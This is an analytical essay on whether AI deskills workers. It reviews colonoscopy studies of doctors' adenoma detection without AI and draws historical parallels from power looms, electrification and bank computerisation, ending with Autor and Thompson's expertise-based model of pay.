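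The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. A doctor who finds adenomas in 28 of 100 patients has a rate of 28%, however many adenomas each patient has. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that international guidelines recommend a rate of at least 25% and that doctors miss roughly a quarter of adenomas in a single examination. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

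The detection rate also depends on who the patients are. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors in Poland found adenomas in about 36% of patients aged 60 or over and 15% of younger ones. At those rates, a clinic whose share of older patients fell from 60% to 50% would see its detection rate drop by about two percentage points, even if its doctors looked just as carefully as before. The rate can also change with withdrawal time, the time the doctor spends looking while pulling the camera out. Any study that compares two detection rates therefore has to show that the patients and withdrawal times were similar.

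Four studies have measured how well doctors detect growths without AI after a period of using it. The two already named reached opposite results, although one followed experienced doctors and the other beginners. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no lasting change in Norway (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) found no decline at a Japanese hospital (*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*).

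| Study | Doctors | Detection without AI | Were they still using AI for other patients? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced | 28.4% before AI, 22.4% after | Yes |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced | 28.3% before, 27.2% after | No |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 7 less experienced | 31.9% before, 36.3% after | No |
| Okumura and colleagues | 53, none of them beginners | Steady or rising over three years | Yes |
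| Orzeszko and colleagues | 6 newly trained | 35.5% if trained with AI, 30.3% if not | Possibly |

The Norwegian figures count polyps of at least 5 millimetres instead of adenomas, so they aren't directly comparable with the others.

### The fall in Poland

Four Polish centres received an AI detection tool in late 2021 as part of a trial. After that, the tool switched on automatically on some days and off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre to allow for doctors getting used to the tool. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. An editorial on the Japanese study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, wrongly attributes the Polish fall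 mainly to less experienced doctors.

The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before and 145 of 648 after. This fall of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance alone, though the data are compatible with a fall of anywhere from about 1.5 to 10.5 points. Detection fell at all four centres.

Critics immediately pointed to the increased caseload. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the extra work may have left doctors tired or short of time. But these figures cover only diagnostic colonoscopies, which rose mainly because Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022 and so freed appointments for people on the waiting list. The doctors' total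 workload may have grown much less.

It is more worrying that the patients changed. Those in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both and still found a fall, but they adjusted for age only by dividing patients into those over and under 60. They also didn't know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. And they had no record of withdrawal times, so they couldn't check whether doctors were spending less time looking. (If doctors did hurry more, AI could be the reason, so a shorter withdrawal time wouldn't necessarily clear it.)

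On days when the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before they had any AI. Having AI may have made them less careful whether or not it was on, with the tool only partly making up for this. Or the later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas to find. The study can't separate these explanations, because every patient in the later period came to a centre that had AI.

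If the first interpretation is right, it also casts doubt on trials that found a benefit from AI. Many of these trials compare colonoscopies with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues point out that if doctors do worse without AI because they use it for other patients, the trials will make AI look better than it is.

Shazia Siddique, a gastroenterologist, draws a different lesson, that the best performers slipped the most, in UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, a commentary from a diagnosis programme at the University of California, San Francisco. Detection rates did fall furthest at the two centres where they had been highest, at one of them from 39.7% to 27.6%. But a centre that has had an unusually good three months will usually do less well in the next three, with or without AI. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this effect, called regression to the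 mean, may have played a part. It could explain why rates fell more at some centres than at others, but it is a poor explanation for a fall at all four.

The small number of doctors is a bigger problem. Five of the 19 were women, and their detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. Among the 14 men it fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be chance. The five women accounted for about two-thirds of the overall fall. AI may affect men and women differently, but it is at least as likely that something else changed for a few of those five.

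One common criticism is weaker than it looks because it relies on two imprecise measures. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, fell significantly, and argues that this is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43. That is as large a proportional drop as in the main result, though the estimate wasn't precise enough to rule out chance. Advanced adenomas were so rare that the study could not have detected a 50% fall or rise in how often doctors found them.

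Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks the doctors may have changed their habits instead. Switching the AI on and off meant the doctors still got plenty of practice without it, which supports his view. They did 648 colonoscopies without AI in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. If AI caused the fall, it probably did so by changing how hard they looked. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it.

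In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe this as "skill reallocation". Doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths may spend less effort on scanning each image and more on exposing every part of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. That could be sensible while the AI is on. But the Polish doctors didn't find noticeably more advanced adenomas or cancers, so there is no evidence yet that they used the freed attention well. In their reply, the Polish researchers call their study "hypothesis-generating", which seems right. Detection without AI fell while these centres were introducing AI, but AI and a change in the patients are both plausible causes.

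### No lasting change in Norway

Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the Polish study, also worked on the Norwegian one. Pedersen and colleagues had 13 doctors do colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Each doctor aimed to do at least 100 in each phase, and together they did 5,013. The study compares each doctor's performance across phases, so a difference in talent between two groups can't explain the result.

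Experienced doctors' rate barely changed from its initial 28.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. But the data are compatible with a final rate between about 23% and 31%, so Pedersen and colleagues can't rule out a fall nearly as large as the one in Poland. A moderate loss among experienced doctors would fit both studies, even though their conclusions seem to conflict.

The average detection rate of the less experienced doctors, who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies when the study began, rose by more than four points, mostly because the share of colonoscopies done by each doctor changed. The three with the lowest rates at the start did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the final phase, so they barely affected the final average. Once Pedersen and colleagues accounted for which doctor did each colonoscopy, the gain almost disappeared.

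This group might have lost out even if their performance did not change. Their final phase came about 17 months after their first, on average, and doctors at that career stage might be expected to improve with practice. If they would have improved without AI, staying level is a kind of never-skilling. Without a comparison group of doctors who never used AI, nobody can tell whether they would have improved.

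Norway's national registry would also miss a decline in doctors' ability to spot tiny adenomas, because it counts only polyps of at least 5 millimetres. The smallest growths, which it leaves out, are the ones AI most often helps doctors find. The registry uses this measure because doctors can judge size by eye, without waiting for a laboratory to identify adenomas, but doctors differ in how they judge it.

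Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish and Norwegian results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. If AI makes doctors less attentive only while they are used to having it, the effect could fade after they stop using it. This would reassure hospitals more about losing AI for months than about losing it for an afternoon.

A simpler explanation may be that the experienced Norwegian doctors didn't become dependent on AI because they paid it little attention. Some found its sound signal distracting, and it didn't help them even while it was on, when their rate was 26.7%.

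### Three years in Japan

The Japanese doctors also kept using AI for some patients, so if AI made doctors inattentive when they worked without it, their results should have shown this too. Okumura and colleagues installed AI in half the examination rooms at one hospital and followed colonoscopies from 2021 to 2023. They matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. According to the journal's *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors took part.

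The researchers divided doctors by whether their detection rate before AI had been above or below 25%. They kept a running score of each group's successes and failures to see whether the group was getting better or worse. Without AI, the stronger group kept improving and the weaker group showed no clear change.

Three years is long enough for a real loss of skill to appear, which is an advantage over the Polish study. But doctors could also have improved over that time for reasons unrelated to AI, and the study had no comparison group that had never used it. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a large decline at this hospital than it is evidence that AI improved doctors' skills. The hospital may also have been a favourable place to test the system, since its developers were on the research team.

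A letter to the journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy reduces the detection* (2026), points out that doctors found more large adenomas, and more than twice as many invasive cancers, in patients examined without AI than in those examined with it. The letter attributes this to AI distracting doctors with trivial growths, so that they overlook serious ones.

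This is possible, but cancers are usually much easier to see than small polyps. If one group had twice as many, a more likely explanation is that more people in it had cancer. The patients weren't randomly assigned, and matching can only balance the characteristics that researchers record. If sicker patients tended to end up in rooms without AI, that would also have raised the detection rate there, making the good results without AI less reassuring.

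### Doctors who trained with AI in Krakow

Orzeszko and colleagues studied doctors learning a skill rather than losing one. Three doctors in Krakow used AI throughout their training, which included at least 500 supervised colonoscopies, and three trained without it. The researchers then compared the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each doctor did without AI after qualifying. The AI tool was the same model as in the Polish study of experienced doctors, but this time the doctors who had used it found adenomas more often. They also detected easily missed flat growths in 12.5% of patients, compared with 7.1% for the doctors trained without AI.

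The study compared two ways of training doctors and had only three doctors for each, so the difference in detection rates could be chance, even though the 6,000 patients make that look very unlikely. There are 20 ways to divide six people into two groups of three, so if training made no difference, there would still be a 1 in 20 chance that the three best doctors all landed in the AI group. Orzeszko and colleagues cite earlier research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%, so a gap of five percentage points between two groups of three is not surprising. The trainees were also not assigned to their groups at random.

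The study does suggest how AI might help beginners. Those who trained with it took about nine minutes to withdraw the camera, while the others took about eight. Frequent alerts during training may have taught them to look more slowly and thoroughly. Withdrawal times were missing for 38% of the colonoscopies, so even this difference is uncertain. A trial with thirty trainees in each group would be much more informative than one with the same six trainees and ten times as many patients.

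### Whether patients are worse off

Even a real fall in the adenoma detection rate might do patients little harm. The rate is useful because doctors who look carefully find more adenomas and also prevent more cancers. But AI can raise the rate without making anyone look more carefully. In the randomised trial *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, most of the extra adenomas that doctors found with AI were tiny, and doctors found about as many advanced adenomas without AI as with it. According to the 2026 review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomised trial has yet shown that AI detection reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

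If finding more tiny adenomas with AI does little for patients, then missing a few more of them without AI may do little harm. But if the Polish doctors found fewer adenomas because they had stopped looking carefully, they could also have been missing more dangerous growths, in numbers too small for the study to detect. To find out, researchers would need to follow patients for years and count the cancers that appear after a colonoscopy found nothing.

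### A lost skill or an unused one

Radiology provides clearer evidence that people can perform worse when they have AI, though not that they lose skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which ten British breast-screening specialists read 60 examinations with and without AI. Among the cancers the AI missed, the typical specialist detected 39% with AI and 71% without it. The specialists still had the skill to find many of those cancers, but they used it less when the AI did not flag them.

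The same can happen when the AI raises a false alarm or gives the wrong rating. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for mammograms, supposedly from a new AI system, and deliberately made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong. Even very experienced radiologists rated only 46% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82% when it was right. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Radiologists would soon stop trusting a real system that made so many mistakes, so the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to hospitals.

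Something similar may have happened in Poland. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes moved less around the screen during a colonoscopy when AI was on. If doctors keep that habit when the AI is off, they will miss more, even though they could still do as well as before if they tried. In that case they may need only a reason to pay attention, rather than the retraining that a lost skill requires.

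Researchers have rarely tested other professions this way. Sánchez searched four medical databases in the summer of 2026 and found only one study of doctors' unassisted skill after routine use of AI, the Polish one. The search was incomplete, since it missed the Norwegian and Japanese studies, but it found no comparable test of radiologists or pathologists. In programming, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* finds only industry usage data and programmers' own reports. Shen and Tamkin tested whether programmers learned something new, not whether they forgot what they already knew.

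The best randomised evidence on experienced office workers is still the trial with patent lawyers. After three months with access to AI, the senior lawyers had become better at working without it. They may be more like Go players than accountants, because they still had to judge every draft. Three months is also a short time for professional skills to decline.

For doctors, critics most often suggest regular practice with the AI switched off. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend this, and also want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately. That is a good idea, since a hospital that records only results with AI would never notice a loss of skill. But the doctors in the Polish study already had what amounts to regular practice, because the AI was off for nearly half of their patients. If AI did cause their detection rate to fall, switching it off now and then won't be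 enough. They would also need a reason to look harder on those days, such as knowing that someone would check how many adenomas they had missed.

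## What mechanisation and computers did to the skills jobs required

Earlier machines often changed jobs much more than AI has changed colonoscopy, which doctors still perform themselves. Those changes also happened long enough ago for historians to know what followed. Most of their evidence is about the skills jobs required, because nineteenth-century employers recorded job titles and wages but rarely tested what workers could do unaided. People disagreed even then about how technology affected those requirements. Brugger and Gehrke (2018) report that Adam Smith and Karl Marx thought new technology mainly deskilled workers, while Charles Babbage also saw ways in which it demanded more skill. Historians have since found evidence of both effects.

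### Making the same product by hand and by machine

In the early 1890s, the US Congress ordered the Commissioner of Labor to investigate how machinery affected production. His agents visited factories with the most advanced machinery and recorded each operation in making a product, the job title of the worker who did it and the time it took. They then collected the same details for making the product by hand. The investigation covered 672 products, such as 100 pairs of men's medium-grade calfskin lace-up shoes. For about a quarter of them, the agents found rural workshops that still used the old methods. For most of the rest, they tracked down employers or workers who had once made the product by hand.

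The department published the results in 1899 and matched hand operations to the corresponding factory operations. Researchers can therefore compare how a workshop and a factory did the same small job, such as cutting out the linings for a shoe. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2024) did this in *De-skilling* for 550 manufactured products and 4,398 matched operations or groups of operations. They sorted the job titles by how much training the work usually required. Skilled craftsmen did 43% of the operations under the hand method and 12% under the machine method. Semi-skilled operatives, who needed little or no training before they started, did most of the rest. When operations are weighted by the time they took, the craftsmen's share fell less, from 36% to 16%.

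Craftsmen lost ground even in work that didn't use steam power, so steam can't be the whole explanation. Nearly half of the factory operations used no powered machinery, and craftsmen's share of those operations fell from 42% to about 18%.

Factory owners chose which operations to power, so simply comparing operations with and without power could be misleading. Atack and colleagues instead looked at the verb that described each operation in the hand workshop. An expert on their team judged which of these activities engineers could have mechanised by the end of the century, such as cutting and sewing, and which they could not, such as overseeing and finishing. Owners had no influence over what was technically possible, so comparing these two groups gives a better estimate of power's own effect. By this estimate, power accounted for about 16% of the deskilling.

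The division of labour seems to have mattered much more. On average, a worker in a hand workshop did nearly half of the operations needed to make a product, while a factory worker did 9%. Someone who only cuts linings doesn't need to know how to make a shoe. This difference accounted for about 45% of the deskilling, although Atack and colleagues don't claim to have shown that it was the cause. The two explanations also overlap, because when a machine makes an operation easy to learn, an owner has more reason to give it to a worker who does nothing else.

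These results give some support to the view that deskilling depends on how employers arrange the work. An insurance company could give the same AI model to people who each handle whole claims or to people who each check one step, and the two jobs would require very different amounts of skill.

The 1899 records probably exaggerate how much deskilling happened in manufacturing as a whole, because the agents sought out the most advanced factories. The comparison also leaves out operations that existed only in factories and products, such as bicycles, that nobody had made by hand, so it would miss any new skilled work in making them. Job titles show how much training people usually needed before they started, not how much they learned afterwards.

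### Learning to run a power loom

Factory weavers had a lot to learn after they started. The power loom automatically moved the threads and the shuttle, as hand weavers had done themselves, but someone still had to replace empty bobbins, deal with broken yarn and notice faults before they ruined the cloth. *More Machines or Better Machines?* (Bessen, 2008) reports that a new weaver might keep a loom running only 20% of the time, and that weavers kept improving for six months or longer.

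Bessen, an economist, studied the payroll records of a cotton mill in Lowell, Massachusetts. Between 1835 and 1855, the average number of looms each weaver tended rose from 1.8 to 3.4, and output per weaver grew by 2.9% a year. The mill kept the same looms throughout, and Bessen estimates that technical improvements explain at most about a tenth of this growth. The weavers seem to have learned to spot trouble earlier and to coordinate their work across several looms. When managers gave them a third loom in 1842, the weavers couldn't keep up at first, so the mill slowed its looms by about 15% and took about a year and a half to return to the original speed.

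Effort alone doesn't explain when the weavers' output rose, although some historians have argued that they simply worked harder. The mill paid them by the piece and kept the old rate for a few months after adding the third loom, then cut it. If effort were the main explanation, output per weaver should have been highest in those months, when extra cloth earned the most. Instead, it showed no clear trend until early 1844, by which time the weavers had much more practice with three looms. They may have been working harder as well.

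In *Was Mechanization De-Skilling?* (2011), Bessen concludes that machines eliminated some weaving skills but made the remaining ones more valuable. This is compatible with the 1899 records, because a factory could need fewer people who knew a whole craft and still depend on operatives who had learned one part of it very well. The Lowell payroll begins after the power loom arrived, so it can't be used to compare the skill of experienced factory weavers with that of hand weavers.

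The mills also had to decide whose learning was worth paying for. According to Bessen's *Technology and Learning by Factory Workers* (2003), most Lowell weavers before 1842 were literate young women from farms who worked there temporarily. Afterwards the mills hired more local people, including Irish immigrants and others who couldn't read. Literate weavers learned new technology faster, but local ones stayed longer, so the mills got more use from what they had learned. The drop in workers' schooling therefore didn't mean that the work required less skill.

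### Why weavers waited decades for higher pay

The weavers' growing skill raised their pay only slightly at first. Their hourly wage was only 9.6% higher in 1855 than in 1835, although each produced over three-quarters more cloth per hour. Their pay rose much faster later. By 1900, according to an account of Bessen's work in The Past Speaks' *Does the historical record suggests that today’s wage stagnation is temporary?* (2015), weavers earned more than twice as much as they had 40 years earlier.

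Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, argues that factory wages rose sharply once employers had standardised technical skills and training. A skill useful to only one employer doesn't help a worker get a better offer from another, but if mills all use similar machines in similar ways, an experienced weaver can threaten to leave. Standardisation could take a long time. In Lee's (2011) interview *James Bessen on the Great Stagnation*, Bessen says that Edmund Cartwright invented the power loom in 1785, but manufacturers didn't make much use of it for a couple of decades and took another couple to standardise the knowledge.

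Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, put more weight on bargaining power. They point out that British cotton weavers' real wages didn't rise for decades, even as cotton became one of the country's largest industries. They argue that automation raises wages only if it also creates enough new work, and that wages are unlikely to rise if workers can't bargain for a share of the gains. This is partly compatible with Bessen's explanation, since workers with skills that other employers want are in a better position to bargain.

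A simpler possible explanation is that there were few productivity gains to share. The American technology think tank ITIF (2020) cites an estimate by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts that British output per worker grew by less than 0.4% a year between 1770 and 1830. That may explain much of the slow growth in British wages, but it can't explain wages in Lowell, where output per weaver rose quickly but pay did not.

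### Why later machines favoured educated workers

In the early twentieth century, new technology began to favour people with more education. *The Origins of Technology-Skill Complementarity* (Goldin and Katz, 1996) explains this by distinguishing machinists, who install and maintain machines and need a lot of skill, from operatives, who use the machines to make things and need much less. Early factories employed many operatives for each machinist, so a smaller proportion of their workers were skilled than in the artisans' shops they replaced. Later factories, such as oil refineries, moved materials through the machines continuously with little handling. They needed fewer operatives, so skilled machinists made up a larger share of the staff.

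Car manufacturing went through all of these stages. Teams of craftsmen built the first cars, fitting the parts together by hand. Standardised parts then allowed less skilled workers to do the assembly, and in 1913 Ford introduced the moving assembly line. Much later, robots replaced many of the assembly workers, and a larger proportion of those who remained were skilled workers who looked after the robots. A study of the industry that ended in 1913 would therefore have found only deskilling.

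Electricity had a similar effect to continuous production. Purchased electricity supplied 9% of manufacturing horsepower in 1909 and 53% in 1929. Electric cranes and conveyors took over much of the hauling, and the proportion of common labourers in iron and steel fell by about half between 1910 and 1931. These machines replaced the least skilled factory workers rather than the craftsmen.

To test their explanation, Goldin and Katz used the 1940 census, the first national one to ask Americans how much schooling they had completed. They looked at male production workers aged 18 to 34, about 27% of whom had completed high school. The proportion was higher in industries that had invested more capital per worker in 1909 and 1919, and in those that had used more purchased electricity. If one industry got 18 percentage points more of its power from purchased electricity than another, its share of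 high-school graduates was typically 3.6 points higher. Employers in these industries wanted people who could read blueprints, solve formulas and understand some chemistry or electricity.

A man who was 34 in 1940 was a small child in 1909, so these workers can't have been the first to run the new machines. Goldin and Katz partly make up for this by showing that the same industries were already paying their production workers more in 1909, 1919 and 1929. Higher pay could have other causes, such as stronger bargaining power, but it probably reflects skill at least in part.

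The effect of the machines is hard to separate from that of the schools. High schools spread rapidly across the United States between 1910 and 1940. Goldin and Katz suggest that this made educated workers cheaper to hire, which may have encouraged firms to adopt technology that needed them. By the early 1920s, as more people graduated, clerks and other ordinary white-collar workers had lost part of their pay advantage over production workers. The new machines probably did increase the demand for educated workers, but taxpayers paid for most of their education.

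### Why case studies and national figures disagree

Braverman argued in 1974 that employers systematically remove skill from work, and sociologists tested the claim in two main ways. Some studied a particular trade or workplace before and after new machines arrived, while others compared the skill levels of all the jobs in a country. Spenner's 1983 review showed that the national studies found much less net change than the case studies. In *The Deskilling Controversy* (1987), Paul Attewell found a mixture of skill gains and losses rather than a general decline.

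Many of the best-known case studies found deskilling, partly because researchers studying how machines affect skill tend to choose trades that required plenty of it to begin with, such as machining or printing. Few would study ditch-digging, where there was little skill to lose. Choosing cases this way makes losses easier to find than gains, even if every study is accurate.

Case studies also miss jobs that appear elsewhere. Suppose a furniture maker replaces ten craftsmen with ten machine operators, while ten farm labourers in the same county become bookkeepers. Someone who studies only the furniture maker will find deskilling, even though the average skill level across the county may have stayed the same or even risen.

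Atack and colleagues cite estimates by Katz and Margo that skilled production workers' share of American manufacturing jobs fell by 17 percentage points between 1850 and 1910, while the share of operatives and labourers rose by seven. Growth in white-collar jobs must have made up much of the remaining ten points. In *Technical Change and the Relative Demand for Skilled Labor*, Katz and Margo (2014) call this a hollowing out, because the shares of jobs at both ends of the skill range grew while the share in the middle fell. In the economy as a whole, however, the share of low-skilled jobs fell, the share of middle-skilled jobs held steady, and the share of high-skilled jobs grew.

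National figures are also limited because they usually rely on a standard skill rating for each occupation, which officials may not update for years. If every machinist lost the skilled half of the job, the figures would show no loss of skill until the ratings were updated. National studies therefore detect shifts between occupations better than changes within them. A finding of little net change could hide a fall in the skill that existing jobs require, offset by growth in more skilled occupations.

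The national average would have been little comfort to craftsmen in 1890, but it is still useful for judging whether a society is moving towards less skilled work, which many people took Braverman to be predicting.

### One technology in two departments of a bank

Computers could deskill one job and enrich another in the same building. In *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002), David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane studied a large American bank that had begun processing digital images of cheques instead of passing the paper cheques around.

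In the department that handled deposits, clerks had typed in the amount on each cheque. Software could now read many of the amounts, so the bank needed fewer people to do this. Managers divided up the remaining work, and some clerks spent their time typing in the amounts the software couldn't read. Another department dealt with exceptions, such as overdrawn accounts and requests to stop a payment, which it had split among specialists. Once clerks could call up a cheque on screen, it became easier to give one person all the problems with a customer's account. That job was more varied and required broader knowledge.

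This is only one bank, so it can't show which outcome is more common. But both departments had the same technology and the same employer, which presumably wanted to save money in both, so neither the technology nor the wish to save money can explain the difference on its own. The departments differed in the work that remained after the computer had done its part, and in whether managers saw an advantage in combining that work or splitting it up.

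Cash machines also changed the work they left to people. Bessen reports that the number of tellers in a typical urban branch fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened 43% more of them in urban areas. Together, those figures imply about 7% fewer tellers in urban branches, but Bessen finds that the total number of teller jobs did not fall as the machines spread. Many of these jobs have since disappeared as customers moved to online banking. Tellers spent less time handling cash and more time getting to know customers and selling them financial products. This takes a different skill from counting money all day without making a mistake, though not obviously more skill, and some tellers who were good at handling cash were probably bad at it.

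### Who gained and who lost

The people who gained were often not the ones who had lost. British hand weavers earned an average of 240 pence a week in 1806 and less than 100 by 1820, according to Knowable Magazine's account of Acemoglu and Johnson's work. American weavers' wages rose after 1860, too late and in the wrong country to help them. Similarly, the labourers whom electric cranes replaced could rarely become electricians. Economists who say that technology eventually raised the demand for skill are usually comparing one generation with another.

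Computers also benefited some workers more than others within the same occupation. Bessen describes how graphic designers who had trained for print had to learn to design for the web and then for phones. Those in the top 10% earned far more, while the typical designer's pay had hardly changed in 30 years. Schools were still teaching mainly print design, and employers were reluctant to train people who might leave, so the best designers taught themselves. This resembles the early decades of the power loom, when skill at the loom was valuable but workers had no standard way to learn it or prove they had it.

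The long delays make it hard to say how much of the eventual gain came from technology. By the time skilled production jobs were spreading, the United States had also built thousands of high schools. If it hadn't, firms might have paid much more for the few educated workers, or designed machines that didn't need them. This is a reason to be careful with the claim that skills recovered after earlier automation, since people did a lot to make them recover.

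### Whether AI will follow the same pattern

The best reason to expect something similar from AI is that people have repeatedly underestimated how much there was to learn about using a new machine. The power loom did, to some extent, replace skilled weavers with unskilled ones, but weavers took decades to get the most out of it. Programmers who supervise several AI agents at once may be in a similar position to the Lowell weavers when they got their third loom. Newport expects this work to need little skill, but an observer in the 1830s might have said roughly the same about tending looms.

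Early evidence can also mislead. A study of weavers' wages in 1855 would have been accurate and still have missed most of what followed.

However, some of the conditions that helped workers in the past may be missing. The Lowell weavers had decades to master one kind of machine, because their mill used the same looms from the 1830s until 1867. AI companies often replace their models within months, so a skill such as knowing which mistakes a model tends to make could be obsolete before workers have fully learned it, let alone before employers have agreed on how to recognise and reward it. This would matter less if some of that skill carried over from one model to the next.

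AI may also weaken the mechanism that Goldin and Katz describe. Electrified factories needed more skilled workers because someone had to install and maintain the machines. AI can write and repair software, including some that other AI systems depend on. If it also takes over most of its own installation and maintenance, firms could automate less skilled jobs without hiring many skilled workers to support the automation. Firms still need people for some of this work, but they could need fewer as the models improve.

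More schooling may also be harder to rely on this time. Sending teenagers to high school instead of to work at 14 was a big improvement, and it taught them general abilities that machines of the time didn't have. Most young people in rich countries already finish high school, and many go to university. They could learn different things there, but it is less clear what. Students can also use AI to avoid learning, as the experiments with chatbots suggest, which they couldn't do with earlier machines such as electric motors.

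These precedents also leave out part of what people fear about AI. They are mostly about the skills jobs required, and offer little evidence on whether people could manage when the machine stopped. A shoe factory that lost power could usually wait for repairs and deliver the shoes late rather than finish the order by hand. Doctors and pilots sometimes have to carry on without the machine, and a rise in the average skill of jobs across the economy wouldn't give them the skills to do so.

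There have been very few changes on this scale, and they weren't independent. Electrification followed steam in many of the same industries, and computers arrived in workplaces that electricity had already transformed. Three or four connected cases, most of them from Britain and the United States, are enough to show that skill requirements can recover after a fall, but too few to estimate how likely that is to happen again.

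Researchers may not have to wait half a century to find out, though. Bessen could see the weavers learning because the mill had recorded each weaver's monthly output. Software firms keep far more detailed records of who changed what and how well it worked. Researchers could use them to test whether people who have supervised AI agents for two years keep any advantage over equally able newcomers when a new model arrives.

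## Whether AI takes the hard or the easy part of a job

Software that read cheques narrowed jobs in one department of a bank and broadened them in another, partly because it left the two departments different work to do. Economists have since generalized this observation. The work that remains in a job requires less skill if a machine takes over the hardest part, and more if it takes over the easiest part.

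Suppose a claims handler at a small insurance company does five tasks, each scored out of 10 for the skill it takes. She files letters (2), enters customers' details (3), answers telephone enquiries (4), checks whether a policy covers the damage (6) and settles disputed claims (10).

| What the machine does | Scores of the tasks left | Average | Hardest task left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2, 3, 4, 6, 10 | 5 | 10 |
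| Settles disputed claims | 2, 3, 4, 6 | 3.75 | 6 |
| Files letters | 3, 4, 6, 10 | 5.75 | 10 |

The machine takes one task out of five whether it settles disputes or does the filing, so counting tasks doesn't distinguish the two cases. The difficulty of the hardest remaining task matters in addition to the average difficulty, because it limits who can do the job. If the machine settles disputes, the company can hire people who could never have settled one, whereas the job is no easier to get into if the machine does the filing.

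The same task can be the hard part of one job and the easy part of another. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) gives the example of proofreading, which is expert work for an editorial assistant but a minor chore for a professor. Proofreading software could therefore deskill the assistant's job and upskill the professor's.

### Scoring expertise by the words in job descriptions

Autor and his MIT colleague Neil Thompson had already tested the principle on four decades of American data in *Expertise* (2025). They gave every task in hundreds of occupations a skill score based on the wording of official job descriptions, reasoning that specialists develop their own words for things that outsiders rarely discuss. They counted a word as expert if it was rare and tended to appear in one subject. "Elasticity" qualifies because it usually appears in economics, while "pernicious"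 is rare but doesn't qualify because people use it about law, medicine, literature and many other subjects.

Autor and Thompson took word frequencies from a guide to 60,000 samples of American school and college reading. The guide gives each word an index of 10 × (log₁₀U + 4), where U is its frequency per million words, adjusted for how widely it is spread across subjects. "Color" has an index of 61 and "luminance" 30.5, so "luminance" is roughly a thousand times rarer. They subtracted the index from 100 so that rarer words would score higher. They then averaged the scores of the words in each task and of the tasks in each occupation, with some corrections for words that are rare but familiar to children.

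The score is crude. Official descriptions of executive jobs use vague phrases such as "prepare plans", so some senior jobs score too low. Dental assistants score higher than computer scientists, who earn more than twice as much. But the score predicts pay. Among occupations with similar proportions of graduates, those that scored one standard deviation higher paid about 15% more in 1980 and 19% more in 2018.

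Autor and Thompson compared the official descriptions of 303 occupations in 1977 and 2018 to see how the jobs had changed. Because the wording was rarely the same in both years, they used a language model to match tasks with similar meanings. They counted a 1977 task with no close match in 2018 as removed, and a 2018 task with no close match in 1977 as added.

### Why pay and employment can move in opposite directions

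Computers took over much of the routine work of both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks mostly lost simpler tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and kept the ones that required solving problems. Inventory clerks lost the tracking and pricing calculations, which had been the most skilled part of their job, and kept the counting and stocking.

| | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Hourly pay in 1980 | Hourly pay in 2018 |
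|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

These pay figures are adjusted for inflation. Inventory clerks started out earning slightly more than accounting clerks and ended up earning about a third less, even though the number of inventory clerks had nearly tripled.

If automation only changed how many workers employers want, pay and employment should rise or fall together. Autor and Thompson argue that automation also changes how many people can do the job. In their model, workers can do only tasks up to their own level of expertise, and they must do every task in their job that a machine doesn't. When computers took over the inventory clerks' calculations, people who couldn't have done them could now get the job, and the added competition lowered pay while employment rose.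 When computers took over the accounting clerks' simpler tasks, each clerk could do more of the difficult work, which raised pay, but people without the expertise still couldn't get the job.

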